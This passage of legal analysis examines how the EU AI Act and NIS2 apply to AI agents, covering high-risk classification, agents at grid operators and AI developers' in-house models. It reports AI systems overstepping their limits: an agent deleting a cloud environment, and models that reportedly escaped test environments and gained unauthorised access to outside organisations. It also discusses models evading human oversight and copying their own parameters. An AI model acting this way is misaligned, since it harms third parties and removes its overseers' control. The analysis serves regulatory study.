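*AI Agents Under EU Law* is consistent with this, since it classifies agents by where they are used, not how they are built. It sorts them into nine groups and lists the rules each is likely to trigger. Recruitment agents are high-risk. Coding agents trigger the transparency duties in Article 50 and, if their code goes into products with digital elements, the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU cybersecurity law. Operations agents are high-risk only in critical infrastructure.

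The agent can still affect whether the screening program complies. Whoever provides that program must show that it was properly designed and tested, whether people or agents wrote the code.

Before a high-risk system enters service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Suppose the bank's operations agent speeds up a slow credit-scoring system by switching off one of its checks. The agent is not high-risk, but credit scoring of individuals is, so the bank might have to assess the scoring system again, even though no employee chose to make the change.

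The distinction between tool and product no longer holds if the agent keeps working inside the product. An agent that adjusts the screening criteria while applications are coming in helps determine who gets an interview. Under paragraph 75, the agent and the screening program would probably count as one high-risk system.

### What high-risk status requires

The provider of a high-risk agent must manage its risks throughout its life (Article 9) and design it to record events automatically (Article 12) and to let people monitor and interrupt it (Article 14). The provider must also meet requirements on data, accuracy and cybersecurity, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. For an agent that rates engineers, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, because biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessor.

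Deployers have fewer duties than providers. They must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the agent's logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. A firm that builds an agent for its own use has both sets of duties.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Kiro outage would almost certainly not have met this test even if Kiro had been high-risk, because customers only temporarily lost a cost-tracking tool.

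Article 73 is also an awkward fit for internal systems because it refers to high-risk systems "placed on the Union market", which an agent built for a firm's own staff arguably never is. As a deployer, the firm would still have to inform the authorities of any serious incident it identifies, under Article 26. The maximum fine for breaching most of these duties is the same as for breaching Article 50.

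The classification rules and main duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Union postponed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 73 has no new date, but it has little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

Providers that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was out by then. Systems already in service before a cut-off date are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. Agents may not keep this exemption for long, because firms often replace the underlying model, and a new model could well count as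 a significant change.

### Can an agent meet these duties?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently go on the EU market. Drift, the paper's main concern, means that an agent gradually starts to act in ways that nobody assessed. Choosing between documented tools is not a problem if the provider tested for it. Retraining the model on data from live use may count as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it. The hardest case is an agent that builds up memory across sessions or combines its tools in ways its provider never anticipated. If the provider cannot detect such changes, it cannot show that the agent is still the system it assessed.

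The paper also argues that instructions are not a reliable safeguard. A model may ignore an instruction not to delete files, so the software around it must make deletion impossible. Human oversight must also be enforced from outside the model, because the model may have learned in training to evade it. For irreversible actions, such as changing a production database, reviewing the logs may be too late, and a person may have to confirm the action first.

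This reasoning is convincing, although the paper's claim that the requirements are already binding predates the postponement. Its conclusion also applies only to drift that cannot be traced. The paper suggests making drift traceable by saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and comparing its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed. That should be feasible for an agent that rates engineers, which needs few tools and no lasting memory. It would be much harder for an operations agent with wide access to production, but the Act rarely makes such an agent high-risk outside critical infrastructure, so its provider would rarely need to do this.

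## Is an agent at a critical infrastructure operator high-risk?

An AI agent that protects an electricity grid from physical damage is high-risk under the AI Act. An agent that only writes or installs software for the grid probably is not, if regulators follow the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines. But the Act also covers systems whose failure would endanger people, so a maintenance agent could become high-risk once it has access to the control room.

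Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission adds the condition that a member state must have formally identified the operator as critical.

### Which operators count

Point 2 leaves out much of what people usually call critical infrastructure. Payments and hospitals are not on the list, so point 2 does not cover the bank's operations agent, however much depends on it. The European Commission also excludes oil, hydrogen and the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations. AI built into trains or aircraft may instead be high-risk as part of a regulated product.

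The listed sectors are broad. Electricity includes generation, transmission, distribution, supply and storage. Digital infrastructure includes cloud services, data centres, public telecoms networks and the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use.

The condition about the operator comes from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services from disruptions such as floods and sabotage. It required each member state to identify, by 17 July 2026, the operators on its territory whose failure would significantly disrupt an essential service. The Commission would treat a safety component as high-risk only if one of these "critical entities" uses it. The same agent could therefore be high-risk at one grid company but not at another.

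This condition has a weak basis in the text. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the directive, and that definition covers any asset or network needed for an essential service, whoever runs it. In point 2, the word "critical" appears before "digital infrastructure" but not before the supply of electricity or water. A court could decide that the Act covers a small grid company that no member state has identified. The heading of point 2, "critical infrastructure", supports the Commission's reading, and a formal list is much easier to apply than arguing case by case about which assets are necessary.

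The condition also means that a seller may not know whether its product is high-risk, because operators can keep their status confidential. The European Commission considers this manageable because a seller can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and a critical entity can demand compliance in its contract without explaining why. An operator that builds its own agent doesn't have this problem, since it knows its own status. But providers have to classify a system before it enters service, and the Commission does not explain what happens if a member state identifies the operator as a critical entity only after that.

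### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a system is a safety component if it performs a safety function, meaning it is intended to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them.

For infrastructure, the European Commission turns this into a test of physical integrity. The AI system must directly protect the infrastructure from risks that would lead to physical harm to people or physical damage to property. The Commission would accept a system as a safety component only if it does at least one of six things:

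- detects situations that may directly lead to such harm, for example abnormal behaviour in the infrastructure's operation;
- detects a need for maintenance or inspection, such as a worn part, where neglecting it could endanger the infrastructure and people;
- prevents harm, for example by blocking a start-up when something looks abnormal;
- controls or limits possible harm by adjusting how the infrastructure runs;
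- reduces the consequences of a dangerous situation, for example by triggering a safe stop;
- controls or supervises another system that performs a safety function.

Tools that merely support staff, supply information, organise work or improve efficiency do not qualify. Tools that only prevent non-physical harm or only serve cybersecurity do not qualify either. The Commission's examples of purely cybersecurity tools include decoy systems that lure attackers and software that detects unauthorised logins.

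In the cloud examples, a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk because it protects the building and the people in it. Systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise the network, predict its load or answer technicians' questions about network maintenance are not high-risk. An agent like Kiro would not be either, because deleting a cloud environment does no physical damage to a data centre. This would be true even if Kiro had taken down far more than a cost-tracking tool and its operator were a critical entity. The Commission similarly notes that software that optimises traffic flow may affect the availability of a service without directly protecting anything physical.

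The European Commission also wants assessors to consider whether another system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. For example, it does not treat a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines as high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. Electricity grids have similar protection from relays, which automatically cut off a line when they detect a fault. Such protection should presumably count only if the agent cannot change it, because an agent with write access to both the main control software and the relay settings could disable the protection and cause the fault.

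### Does a dangerous failure count?

Under Article 3(14), a system is a safety component if it has a protective function or if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. The six functions cover only the first case. The Commission's draft, however, would count a system used in infrastructure only if it has a protective function.

The European Commission clearly applies the failure test to regulated products. Its online summary of that rule gives the example of AI that times the closing of lift doors. The provider may want only an efficient lift, but a malfunction could injure someone, so the system is a safety component. Lane assistance meant to make driving more pleasant also qualifies, because it could steer a car into a collision. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, describes purpose and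 failure as separate ways for a system to qualify as a safety component. It gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently but could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide if it failed.

The wording of the Act gives little reason to treat infrastructure differently from products. Article 6(1), on products, and point 2 of Annex III, on critical infrastructure, both refer to systems "intended to be used as" safety components, and the Act defines "safety component" only once. If software that closes lift doors can meet that definition without a protective purpose, so can software that operates a high-voltage switch.

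The July amendments strengthen this argument. Their exclusion for automation and efficiency tools, in Article 6(1a), applies throughout the Act, so it also covers Annex III. But in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". Because Article 6(1b) does not mention property, a pure automation agent that could ruin a transformer without endangering anybody would probably remain excluded.

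The Commission's best support is recital 55, which explains point 2. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for it to function. A fire alarm fits that description, while the software that runs the grid does not. A second, practical argument is that if failure alone were enough, much of the AI in a control room might be high-risk. The European Union says it changed the definition because the old one could have extended the category further than the risks justified.

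The failure test still seems the better reading. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot cancel part of it, and the legislators kept the failure test when they narrowed the rest of the definition. The Commission also relies on failure in its road traffic examples. It classes as high-risk a traffic control system that gives some vehicles priority, partly because a malfunction could cause collisions or delay ambulances. It also classes real-time translation between a control centre and drivers as high-risk, although the tool does not directly protect a road or a bridge.

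The law firm William Fry praises the draft guidelines as restrained. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) finds them broad, but is referring to regulated products, where they cover more systems than businesses may have assumed. Neither firm explains why a dangerous failure should count towards a high-risk classification in a lift but not in a control room.

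The Commission could resolve this in the final guidelines, which it must publish by August 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It will need to revise the draft anyway, because the draft predates the amendments. A change to Annex III itself looks less likely, because the Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and concluded that it needed no immediate changes. AI agents may get more attention later, since the Act's Advisory Forum discussed them in November as a possible subject for its advice (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

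The starting date of the new paragraphs is also uncertain. *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, gives 2 August 2028, eight months after the high-risk rules begin to apply to infrastructure. The Future of Privacy Forum says the classification rules for Annex III all start on 2 December 2027, which makes more sense for paragraphs that help to classify those systems. Under the later date, operators would not have the exclusion for automation during those eight months, but the failure test would still apply because it is in Article 3(14).

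### Conflicting examples

Operators are likely to look first at the draft's examples. In those for electricity, the European Commission classes a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions, such as distributing load, keeping the grid stable or shutting it down. But it excludes another anomaly detector because a human operator checks the results and the system merely "exists to enrich the decision-making process".

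That reason is hard to reconcile with paragraph 70 of the same draft, where the Commission says that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. A high-risk detector that supports decisions also leaves them to people. The purpose of the results may explain the different classifications. The excluded detector provides a basis for future improvements, while the high-risk one helps staff run the grid from minute to minute.

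This explanation fails for a third system, which warns the control centre of an impending outage so that staff can switch loads in time. The system supports live decisions about the grid, but the Commission excludes it as one precaution among several. It adds that a false warning would not create an outage. That is true, but the system could also miss a real outage. The Commission does count missed detections for a high-risk system that detects heavy vehicles on weak bridges, since the bridge might collapse before anyone noticed.

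The Commission is also inconsistent about detection and maintenance. It lists both among its six safety functions, but it excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect problems, and it excludes predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines. It notes that traffic can function without the excluded road tools, as if this counted against high-risk status, but uses the same fact about the bridge detector to show that the system is an additional safety component, "comparable to an emergency button".

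An operator could therefore find an example to support either answer for many monitoring tools. Agents that act have a weaker claim to exclusion, because several of the exclusions depend on the system not acting on its own. The outage detector only sends warnings, the patrol robots cannot intervene, and the traffic tool does not directly trigger changes. An agent that installs new settings in a control room has none of these limits.

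### Classifying the grid operator's agent

If a member state has identified the grid operator in the third example as a critical entity, whether the operator's agent is high-risk depends on what the agent is for, what it can change and whether a dangerous failure is enough for that classification.

| What the agent does | Under the Commission's draft | If dangerous failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
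| Drafts code that engineers test and install | Not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
| Deploys ordinary updates and settings to control software | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk, unless independent equipment prevents harm |
| Changes the settings of protective equipment | Probably high-risk | High-risk |
| Shuts down part of the grid when it detects danger | High-risk | High-risk |
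| Does maintenance, but could cut the power by mistake | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk |

An agent that only drafts code is the easiest case. Its purpose is to help engineers write software, and a mistake in a draft endangers nobody until someone installs it. Human approval cannot take a system out of a listed use, but writing software is not a listed use. The agent's classification would not change even if its code ended up somewhere dangerous, such as in the program that controls the relays, and the AI Act does not cover that program if it contains no AI. The case is less clear if engineers approve changes without reading them, because the agent's mistakes could then reach the grid with few other checks.

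The agent in the original example goes further, since it deploys changes to the control software. Under the draft, this kind of maintenance looks like automation with no protective purpose. That changes if the agent also corrects the relays' settings, because it would then control a system that performs a safety function. The operator should therefore specify which settings the agent may change, since "maintenance of control-room systems" could describe either case.

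The operator might also argue that the agent is a cybersecurity tool, because many software updates fix security flaws. This would work only if cybersecurity were the agent's sole purpose, but an agent that also corrects settings has a second purpose. The Commission's example of such a tool in the electricity sector is a network monitor that works independently of the systems controlling the physical grid, whereas this agent writes directly to those systems. Security laws may impose other duties on the operator, but they do not affect whether the agent is high-risk under the AI Act.

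Under the failure test, the maintenance agent is probably high-risk. A wrong setting could leave staff unable to disconnect a live cable that a storm has brought down on a street. The relays would often cut the power, but a cable lying on dry ground may draw too little current to trip them. The operator could fairly object that Article 6(1b) requires a failure that "would" endanger people, and that this one would do so only in a storm. But the Commission treats lane assistance as a safety component, even though its failure is also harmless unless another car or a wall is nearby. A better defence would be to show that separate equipment, which the agent cannot alter, would keep people safe.

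An agent that shuts down part of the grid when it detects danger is high-risk on either reading, because the Commission lists triggering a safe stop as a safety function. It would still be high-risk if a person had to confirm each shutdown. Using one agent to detect danger and another to shut down the equipment would not change this either, because the Commission would assess linked agents as one system.

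The exemptions in Article 6(3) are unlikely to help here either. They are more useful to a grid operator than to an employer, because a grid agent doesn't need to profile people. But the European Commission refuses to apply them to the fire alarm controller because it helps prevent direct damage, and a shutdown agent does the same. The operator has a better case for exempting the maintenance agent. If engineers choose each update and the agent only installs it, the operator could call this a narrow procedural task, but that argument fails once the agent chooses the settings itself.

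If such an agent is high-risk, a national authority will supervise it. The AI Office normally supervises providers that supply both a system and its underlying model, but the amended Article 75 makes an exception for infrastructure. A grid operator and the large AI developer that sold it an agent would therefore both deal with a national authority. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that several member states had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems.

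The hardest case is a maintenance agent that could cut the power by accident, for example because it has permission to restart any server, including one that controls a substation. Under the draft, almost none of the Act's high-risk duties apply to this agent, while all of them apply to an agent built to shut down the grid safely. The accidental shutdown may be more dangerous, since nobody has designed or tested it. If the failure test applies, the operator has to consider the agent's permissions as well as its intended task, and removing its access to the substation server might be enough to keep it out of the high-risk category.

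## Do the EU's model rules reach an AI developer's own in-house agents?

An AI developer that runs an agent on its own unreleased model probably has to follow the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models if the model is among the most advanced and staff in the EU use the agent. This conclusion depends heavily on one recital, and a court could reject it. The rules more clearly apply if the developer later sells the model in the EU, because the duties then extend back into the model's development.

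These rules matter mainly for the fourth example, the developer whose agent writes and repairs the code for training and testing its next models.

### What the model rules require

An agent is an AI system that contains a model (the trained network), and the Act sets separate duties for systems and models. An agent can therefore be subject to the system rules even if the model rules do not apply to the developer's model.

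Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Providers of such models must write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the adaptation takes more than about a third of the original training computation. The Commission expects few firms to reach that level at present.

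Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks.

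The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so this duty can arise before training starts.

None of these duties directly limits what an agent may change on a live system. A developer that had properly assessed the risk and judged it acceptable could let its agent deploy changes to the training code unsupervised and still comply.

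### The argument from recital 97

Article 2(1)(a) covers a provider's own use of a system, but for models it refers only to placing them on the market. A developer could therefore argue that a model it never sells is outside the Act.

The main reply rests on Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, under which a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An in-house agent seems to fit this description exactly. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". A model can do little for a company until someone connects it to tools, data and computing power, and by then it is part of a system. On this view, the only in-house models outside the Act are those not yet built into a working system.

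Pistillo also argues that excluding in-house models and the systems built on them would be perverse, because the Act would then apply to a developer's weaker internal systems but not to its most capable ones. This argument is less convincing, because the Act could still cover an in-house agent as a system even if its model rules don't apply to in-house models.

Recital 97 also exempts providers from the model duties when they use their own models for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This exception could cover many in-house coding agents. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, treats this as a third condition, limiting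 the exception to models without systemic risk. A leading developer's newest model would almost certainly not qualify.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list using a model in internal processes as an example of placing it on the market, but only if the company needs those processes to supply others with a product or service, or if they affect people's rights in the EU. Pistillo cites this example but quotes only the part about internal processes, which makes it sound broader than it is. In full, it would cover a model that keeps a public chatbot running, but not one that only tidies up the company's wiki.

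Code for training the next model falls in between. The company can keep selling its current models without the agent. But if agents write most of its code, as they do at Anthropic, it would struggle to claim that they are not essential to its next product. The same test would matter to the bank if it trained its own general-purpose model. Its agent restarts failed payment services that customers depend on, so the bank would probably owe the basic duties of a model provider too.

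### The case for leaving in-house models out

A developer could reply that recital 97 goes further than the articles allow. The legislators named "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models in the same sentence, which looks deliberate. "Placing on the market" requires a first supply to the EU market as part of a commercial activity, and a company that gives its own engineers a tool has not supplied a market in any ordinary sense. The Court of Justice allows recitals to clarify an article but not to depart from it. Pistillo relies on that principle to reject a broad reading of recital 109 that would have widened a research exemption, and a developer could use it against recital 97 too.

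The definition of a general-purpose model also supports the developer's case. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An agent that writes training code is doing development work, so the developer could argue that its model is not yet a general-purpose model. The Act also describes systemic risk as something that can spread "at scale across the value chain", and a model without customers arguably has no value chain.

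These objections are serious, but they can be answered. The exclusion in Article 3(63) ends when a provider places the model on the market, so it leaves open whether in-house use already counts as placement. An in-house agent's mistakes can also reach customers through the next model it helps to build. And two of the Act's research exemptions use "put into service" for models as well as systems, which suggests that the legislators did not reserve the phrase for systems as carefully as the developer claims.

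The sentence on systemic risk is the best evidence for coverage, and Pistillo makes surprisingly little use of it. It comes directly after the exception for internal processes. If the legislators had wanted to exempt the most powerful in-house models, it is hard to see why they wrote "always" there. Coverage therefore seems a somewhat better reading for models with systemic risk.

Even then, the argument depends on where people use the agent. A developer puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is "in the Union". The rules would probably not cover a Californian developer that gave the agent only to staff in California and never sold the model in Europe. A developer with European offices could try to get the same result by cutting off those offices' access to the agent.

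### Models on their way to release

Many in-house models are later released. Pistillo mentions that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The debate over recital 97 matters less for such models.

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the main phase in which the model learns from huge amounts of data. It counts anything the same developer later does to that model, before or after release, as part of the same lifecycle. So if a company has released one version and runs its agents on a further-trained version, the Commission would treat both as one model that is already on the market. The developer would need to argue about recital 97 only if its agents ran on a model from a new pre-training run.

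Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including the months before release. A developer that plans to sell its newest model in the EU should therefore already be considering what its in-house agents do with that model.

A company becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market. If the developer cancels the release and recital 97 does not apply, it is doubtful whether the Commission could penalise the developer for poor risk assessment, even though the developer would have had to notify the Commission about the model.

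### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models built and put into service specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI developer might argue that this covers its in-house agents, since their purpose is to help with AI research.

Pistillo disagrees, because recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately and leaves it subject to the Act once the system is in service. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which draws a similar line. In REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means work to develop a product or substance further, such as scaling up a manufacturing process in a pilot plant.

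Applied to AI, this would exempt "model organisms", models researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, to study it. It would also exempt models built for research into how neural networks work internally. Pistillo would classify better use of computer chips, or training methods that repair weaknesses in current systems, as product-oriented.

The comparison is useful for judging purpose but weak for judging scale. Computing has no obvious equivalent of a tonne, and Pistillo acknowledges that some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The EU's data protection law points towards a broader view of science, because it includes technological development and privately funded research. Purpose can also be unclear, since a new learning method might begin as a scientific curiosity and end up in the company's next product.

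None of this helps the developer in the fourth example much. Its agent writes code for training future models, which the company presumably intends to sell, so science is not the agent's sole purpose. An agent built only for laboratory experiments but running on the company's general-purpose model is a harder case, because the agent might be exempt while the model is not. Pistillo notes that the wording "AI systems or AI models" could suggest that each qualifies separately. That reading seems sensible, because otherwise a company could exempt its strongest model by building one research tool around it.

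### The exemption for testing before release

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo stresses that this exemption covers work done on the AI, not work the AI does. Once the developer's engineers rely on the agent for their daily tasks, it is in service, and calling it a pilot should not change that. It remains unclear how much of the earlier work is exempt, for example whether all training is.

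The exemption also conflicts with the Commission's view that duties for powerful models apply throughout the model's lifecycle. The two can be reconciled if Article 2(8) protects the experiments themselves, but a company that brings a model to market must also have assessed its risks during development. The notification duty supports this reading, because it can begin before training ends and would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release.

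For the AI developer's agent, the likely results are as follows. They assume that the model has systemic risk, except in the last row.

| The developer's situation | Do the model duties apply? |
|---|---|
| The agent runs on a further-trained version of a model already sold in the EU | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| The model is new, and the developer later releases it in the EU | Yes, and risk assessment should begin before release |
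| The model is new and stays in-house, but staff in the EU use the agent | Probably |
| The model is new and stays in-house, and nobody in the EU uses the agent | Probably not |
| The developer built both model and agent only for scientific experiments | No |

### What the Code of Practice asks about internal use

The Act leaves most details of risk assessment to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can sign to show compliance. Pistillo quotes several measures from its safety chapter that bear on in-house agents:

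- Signatories may proceed with the development, sale or use of a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The Code's glossary counts the signatory's own use.
- For each model they write a Model Report, which describes how the model "has been used and is expected to be used". This includes its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.
- The report must outline how they intend to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.
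- They must treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

The developer in the fourth example would therefore have to disclose that its agent works on the next generation of models, and consider whether that is safe. This is the closest EU rules come to addressing such an agent directly. But the Code explains how to meet duties under the Act and cannot extend them to models the Act does not cover. Neither the Act nor the measures Pistillo quotes expressly settle whether a model that stays in-house is covered, whereas California's law on frontier developers mentions internal use.

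A company that does not sign the Code must show by other means that it complies. The European Commission suggests that such companies compare their own measures with the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and access to their models.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model from the market. The Commission can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is the same maximum as for breaches of Article 50. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

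Most large developers are American, but Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a US address does not put a company beyond the EU's reach. She added that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". This matters for in-house models because outsiders know so little about them. Before it had these powers, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months until the company agreed in June.

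The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks. It expects to use formal powers when these are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, which summarises an official FAQ.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The first test of these powers came almost immediately, when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of the month, Anthropic said its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 31 July, the European Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

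The companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, attributes this account to Euronews, which called the cases the first test of the Act's limits. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models, without naming the companies. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

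The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

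Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed, because both happened during tests. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act needs an update to deal with technology still in testing. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts tests before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". Nobody knows how a court would apply this when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

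The Commission could argue that a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when the model escapes. That reading would fit the rule's purpose, since outsiders need protection once a test reaches their systems. It fits the wording less well, because "testing in real world conditions" more naturally describes a test that somebody has chosen to run outside the laboratory, and the developer did not plan the escape.

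The Commission may have a stronger argument if it treats the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which Bloomberg's sources say is possible. It would then be objecting to how the company prepared for the test, not to the test itself. This argument works best if the model or an earlier version of it was already on the market, since Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before release. If neither had been released, the Commission would have to rely on its broad view of the lifecycle, which the company would have a good chance of defeating in court.

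The duty to report serious incidents raises a similar problem. The European Commission's guidelines say this duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and a model copying its own parameters to the outside. The Commission probably had attacks on the developer in mind, but a model that attacks someone else fits the words "related to the model" reasonably well, especially if it first had to get past the developer's own security.

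If the companies won, these tests would still have to comply with other EU legislation, as Article 2(8) requires of exempt research. But developers would have a reason to describe their in-house agents as experiments for as long as possible. On Pistillo's reading, the exemption ends when a company puts an agent into service, but if only its own engineers use the agent, the company may be the only one that knows when that happened.

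## Do EU cybersecurity and data laws cover what the AI Act leaves out?

Three other EU laws cover much of what the AI Act leaves out, because they apply whether or not a firm uses AI. The NIS2 Directive covers how organisations in certain sectors secure their systems, the Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that firms sell, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. Under these laws, a firm may have to restrict an agent's access, test the changes it makes and report the accidents it causes. But none of them requires a firm to test the underlying model or disclose that an agent acted. Many ordinary retailers are also subject to only one of the three, the GDPR.

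### Which firms NIS2 covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, applies to organisations in listed sectors, including energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Most must also be at least medium-sized, with roughly 50 or more employees, or a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. It covers some organisations, such as telecoms providers and critical entities, regardless of size. Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state writes it into national law and may add stricter rules.

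NIS2 clearly covers the grid operator in the third example. Banking is also a listed sector, but a separate financial law, DORA, replaces much of NIS2 for banks. Retail is not listed, so the retailer is outside NIS2 if its web shop sells only its own goods. If the shop also lets other traders sell to consumers, it is an online marketplace, and NIS2 applies.

It is less clear whether NIS2 covers AI developers. The directive does not list AI development as an activity, but a company that sells access to its models over the internet may count as a cloud provider, which NIS2 defines as one that offers remote, on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources.

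Article 21 protects the systems that covered firms use "for their operations or for the provision of their services", including agents used only inside the firm. Unlike under the AI Act, it doesn't matter whether anyone has supplied the agent or put it into service.

### What NIS2 requires

Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures against anything that could disrupt those systems, from attacks to fires. The measures must include risk analysis, incident handling, backups, access control, supplier security, and secure development and maintenance. Under Article 20, the firm's management must approve and oversee these measures, and can be held liable if the firm breaks the rules.

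The law firm Steptoe suggests that covered organisations "may need" to include agents in their overall cybersecurity planning. That wording seems too cautious for an agent with write access to production, since it can change the systems that Article 21 protects. For example, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the AI Act's high-risk duties probably would not apply to the grid operator's maintenance agent, because it could cut the power only by accident. NIS2 would still require the operator to consider that accident in its risk analysis and prepare to recover from it. The operator could largely choose how, as long as the measures are proportionate to the risk.

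### Detailed rules for cloud companies and marketplaces

Digital businesses have less freedom because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out in detail what Article 21 requires of cloud, data centre and managed service providers, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and a few others. Many of its rules fit agents closely, although it does not mention AI.

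The change management rules cover every release, modification and emergency change to software in operation, and every change to its configuration. The firm must document each change and, depending on its risk assessment, test it and assess its possible impact before making it. In an emergency the firm may depart from the normal procedure, but it must record the result of the change and why it could not follow the procedure. If an operations agent changed settings at night, the firm would have to document each change.

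These rules do not require a person to approve a change, so an agent could in principle test, assess and document its own work. The best argument against this is that the rules on access require "separation of duties". Writing a change and approving it are arguably separate duties that the same agent should not perform. It is unclear whether a second agent could approve the change.

Firms must also give each account only the access it needs, keep a register of access rights and review those rights at planned intervals. Giving an agent the same access as the engineer using it, as AWS reportedly did with Kiro, would be hard to defend under these rules if the agent's task required far less access than the engineer's job. The reviews are also meant to catch engineers whose own permissions are too broad.

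It is less clear whether an agent needs its own account. The regulation requires unique identities for users and for systems, but a "user" is a natural or legal person, so an agent can only be a system. A firm could argue that an agent working through an engineer's account is just a tool, like a script the engineer wrote. The rule against shared accounts would do little to counter that argument, because it concerns accounts that several people share.

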